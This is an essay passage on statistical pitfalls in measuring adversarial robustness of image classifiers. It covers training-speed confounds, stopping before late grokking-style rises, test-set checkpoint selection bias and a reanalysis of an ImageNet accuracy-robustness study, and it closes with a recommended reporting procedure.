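Suppose one network peaks at 50% robust accuracy at epoch 25 and then loses half a point per epoch. A second network goes through the same values at half the speed, so it peaks at epoch 50. At epoch 50 the slow network has 50% robust accuracy and the fast one has 37.5%. The 12.5-point difference comes entirely from training speed. A comparison at epoch 25 would favour the fast network instead.

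Learning rate and batch size are obvious causes of such differences. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 100 epochs take about 78,000 steps in batches of 64 but only 9,800 in batches of 512. Humayun and colleagues' ResNet18 began to gain robustness at around 10,000 steps. Counting steps instead of epochs doesn't fully solve the problem, because larger batches also made the gain start earlier in their experiments.

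Checkpoints with the same training loss are closer to being at the same stage of fitting. For adversarial training, the loss should be measured on adversarial examples. If the two methods minimize different losses, the match is still imperfect, and it is better to compare checkpoints with the same robust training accuracy under the same attack.

### Stopping before a late rise

If robust accuracy is 5% at 10,000 steps, 5% at 50,000 and 40% at 200,000, an experimenter who stops at 50,000 will report that longer training has no effect. The curve up to that point may show no sign of the later increase.

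*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on when training stops. It measured grokking, a late rise in accuracy on new examples, rather than robustness, but the same problem applies. Five networks of depth 2, which differed only in their random seed, all fitted the training set by step 2,000. Four grokked, at steps 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000. The fifth had not grokked when training ended at step 400,000.

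| Training stops at step | Networks that have grokked |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 of 5 |
| 30,000 | 2 of 5 |
| 50,000 | 3 of 5 |
| 250,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 400,000 | 4 of 5 |

The study's average delay of 72,000 steps after fitting leaves out the fifth network, whose delay was at least 398,000 steps. Including it raises the average to at least 137,200 steps. The median, 32,000 steps, is a better summary because it doesn't depend on exactly how long the fifth network would have taken.

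Three of the five depth-8 networks grokked within 400,000 steps, while none of the five depth-4 networks did. Some of the depth-4 networks might have grokked in a longer run, so this result doesn't show that depth 4 prevents grokking. The depth-8 networks also had residual connections and layer normalization, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

### The best of many noisy readings

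A best checkpoint chosen on the test set looks better than the final one even if robustness never declines. Suppose the true robust error is 45% at each of 20 checkpoints, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. A single reading has only a 3.6% chance of falling below 43.2%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.036)²⁰ ≈ 0.52

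On average, the lowest of 20 such readings is 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected best error is 43.1%, while the expected final reading is still 45%. The experimenter therefore finds an apparent decline of about 1.9 points in a run with no real decline. With 200 checkpoints, the expected best error is 42.3%.

The bias also favours unstable methods. If two methods both have a true error of 45% but their readings vary by 0.5 and 2 points, their expected lowest readings over 20 checkpoints are 44.1% and 41.3%. Giving both methods the same number of checkpoints doesn't remove this advantage.

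We can apply the same calculation to Rice and colleagues' best and final scores on CIFAR-10. The ± figures are standard deviations over the last five epochs. The last column below shows roughly how many independent readings at the final level we would need, on average, to get one as low as the best score.

| Run | Best robust error | Final robust error | Difference in standard deviations | Readings needed |
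|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training, Wide ResNet | 43.2% | 51.4% ± 0.41 | 20 | Far more than any run has |
| Cutout, ResNet-18 | 46.7% | 48.8% ± 0.79 | 2.7 | 150 |
| Mixup, ResNet-18 | 46.3% | 49.1% ± 1.32 | 2.1 | 35 |
| Extra unlabelled data, ResNet-18 | 40.2% | 47.1% ± 4.32 | 1.6 | 11 |

Noise of this size can't explain the main result on plain PGD training. But with extra unlabelled data, the difference of 6.9 points is about what we would expect from the lowest of 11 readings without any decline in robustness. Rice and colleagues also attribute this difference mainly to variance rather than robust overfitting, based on the learning curve. The noise calculation is rough because neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent and five epochs give a poor estimate of the spread. If the true standard deviation were 2.6 points, which five readings can't rule out, it would take about 150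 readings to expect a difference this large from noise alone.

The 40.2% score may still be accurate for that one checkpoint. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so sampling error is only about half a point, much less than the observed spread of 4.32. Most of the variation must therefore come from real changes in the network between epochs. The selected checkpoint was probably much more robust than its neighbours, but its score isn't evidence that robustness later declined, and the experimenter shouldn't expect a score that high from stopping at an arbitrary epoch.

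Choosing the checkpoint on a validation set and scoring it on the test set removes the selection bias from the reported score. Rice and colleagues warned against choosing on the test set, but the practice continued. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who cite their study, selected their best models by PGD-10 accuracy on the test set. Using a stronger attack for the final evaluation doesn't fully remove the bias if the test images are the same.

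Rice and colleagues point out that saving the best checkpoint is already common in standard training. It makes little difference there because test loss tends to improve gradually and the best checkpoint usually comes near the end. In adversarial training, saving the best checkpoint can change the result by many points.

### Eighteen finished ImageNet networks

Some studies compare different networks after training and include no training curves. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, including AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and MobileNet. They took 1,000 random images, attacked the ones each network classified correctly, and searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled it. They concluded that more accurate networks tend to be less robust.

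Their best-known result is a formula for the average l-infinity perturbation that an attacker needs to produce a randomly chosen wrong label:

distance = 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062

This gives a distance of 0.038 for AlexNet (56.9% accuracy) and 0.011 for NASNet (82.7%). Halving the classification error lowers the distance by 0.02.

Su and colleagues fitted the formula to only six of the 18 networks, those on the Pareto frontier. A network is on the frontier if no other network is at least as good on both accuracy and robustness and better on one. Robustness therefore always falls as accuracy rises along any such frontier. The fit describes how steep that fall is, but the fall itself is not independent evidence of a trade-off. The formula also can't hold at high accuracy, because it predicts a distance of zero at 88.2% and negative distances above that.

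MobileNet-0.50-160's accuracy of 59.1% was close to AlexNet's, but it was more vulnerable to attack on every measure. Su and colleagues conclude that architecture affects robustness more than size does. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly more robust to l-infinity attacks, and the deeper ResNets were also more accurate. The trend within a family can therefore be the opposite of the trend across families.

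The trend during training could differ from the comparison of finished networks in the same way. In the invented example below, both networks become more accurate and more robust as they train.

| Network | Accuracy, early | Accuracy, final | Distance, early | Distance, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 57% | 0.030 | 0.038 |
| B | 60% | 83% | 0.008 | 0.011 |

If we compared only the final checkpoints, the more accurate network would be less robust, but that wouldn't mean either network lost robustness as its accuracy rose. Su and colleagues had one checkpoint per network, so they couldn't tell from their data whether robustness fell during training.

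The study is informative about the finished networks. Each network was tested on the images it classified correctly, so the more accurate networks may have been attacked on harder images. Su and colleagues repeated the main comparison on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly and found the same trend. This is a good control, although those images are probably easier than average. The results are also a reason not to choose a network by accuracy alone.

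*On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) cites this result as support for a general principle that accuracy and robustness limit each other, but eighteen networks with different architectures are weak evidence for it. Sanyal and colleagues add that the theoretical arguments for an unavoidable trade-off use data on which no classifier could be both accurate and robust. They consider such data unrealistic for images, since people easily recognize slightly altered pictures.

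### A reporting procedure

Rice and colleagues urge researchers to use validation sets and examine learning curves, and Ennadir and colleagues suggest tracking robustness alongside the loss throughout training. The following procedure combines this advice with remedies for the errors above:

1. Before training, fix the length of the run, the attack, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Record the objective, learning-rate schedule, batch size and any known label noise.
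2. Save checkpoints throughout the run, with extra ones around each cut in the learning rate. Attack each checkpoint afresh, and plot clean and robust accuracy on both training and validation images.
3. Plot each random seed separately, and give both epochs and optimization steps.
4. Choose the best checkpoint on the validation set. Report test results for this checkpoint and the final one, with the number of checkpoints searched.
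5. Report the mean and spread of the last several checkpoints. Before calling a difference between best and final a decline, check that it is larger than the search alone would produce and that the curve shows a lasting fall.
6. Compare two methods at their selected checkpoints, at the end of training, and at a similar degree of fit to the training set. If the ranking changes, report all three results.
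7. If no late rise appears, state the number of steps and seeds tested. Include seeds without a rise in any summary of the delay.

Running a strong attack on every checkpoint may take too much compute. It takes less to run a short PGD attack for the full curve and a stronger one, such as AutoAttack, only at the selected checkpoint, the final checkpoint and any sudden change.

Comparing final checkpoints is appropriate when only the deployed model matters. Someone choosing between two finished networks needs to know which is more accurate and robust now, and an earlier peak is irrelevant if the weights from that point no longer exist. The test should use the exact weights that will be deployed and images that weren't used to choose them. The result applies only to those two networks, so showing that one training method is better requires several runs of each.

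The final checkpoint may also come from early stopping. If a method includes a stopping rule, it is fair to judge the method by the resulting network, provided the competing method gets an equally careful rule.
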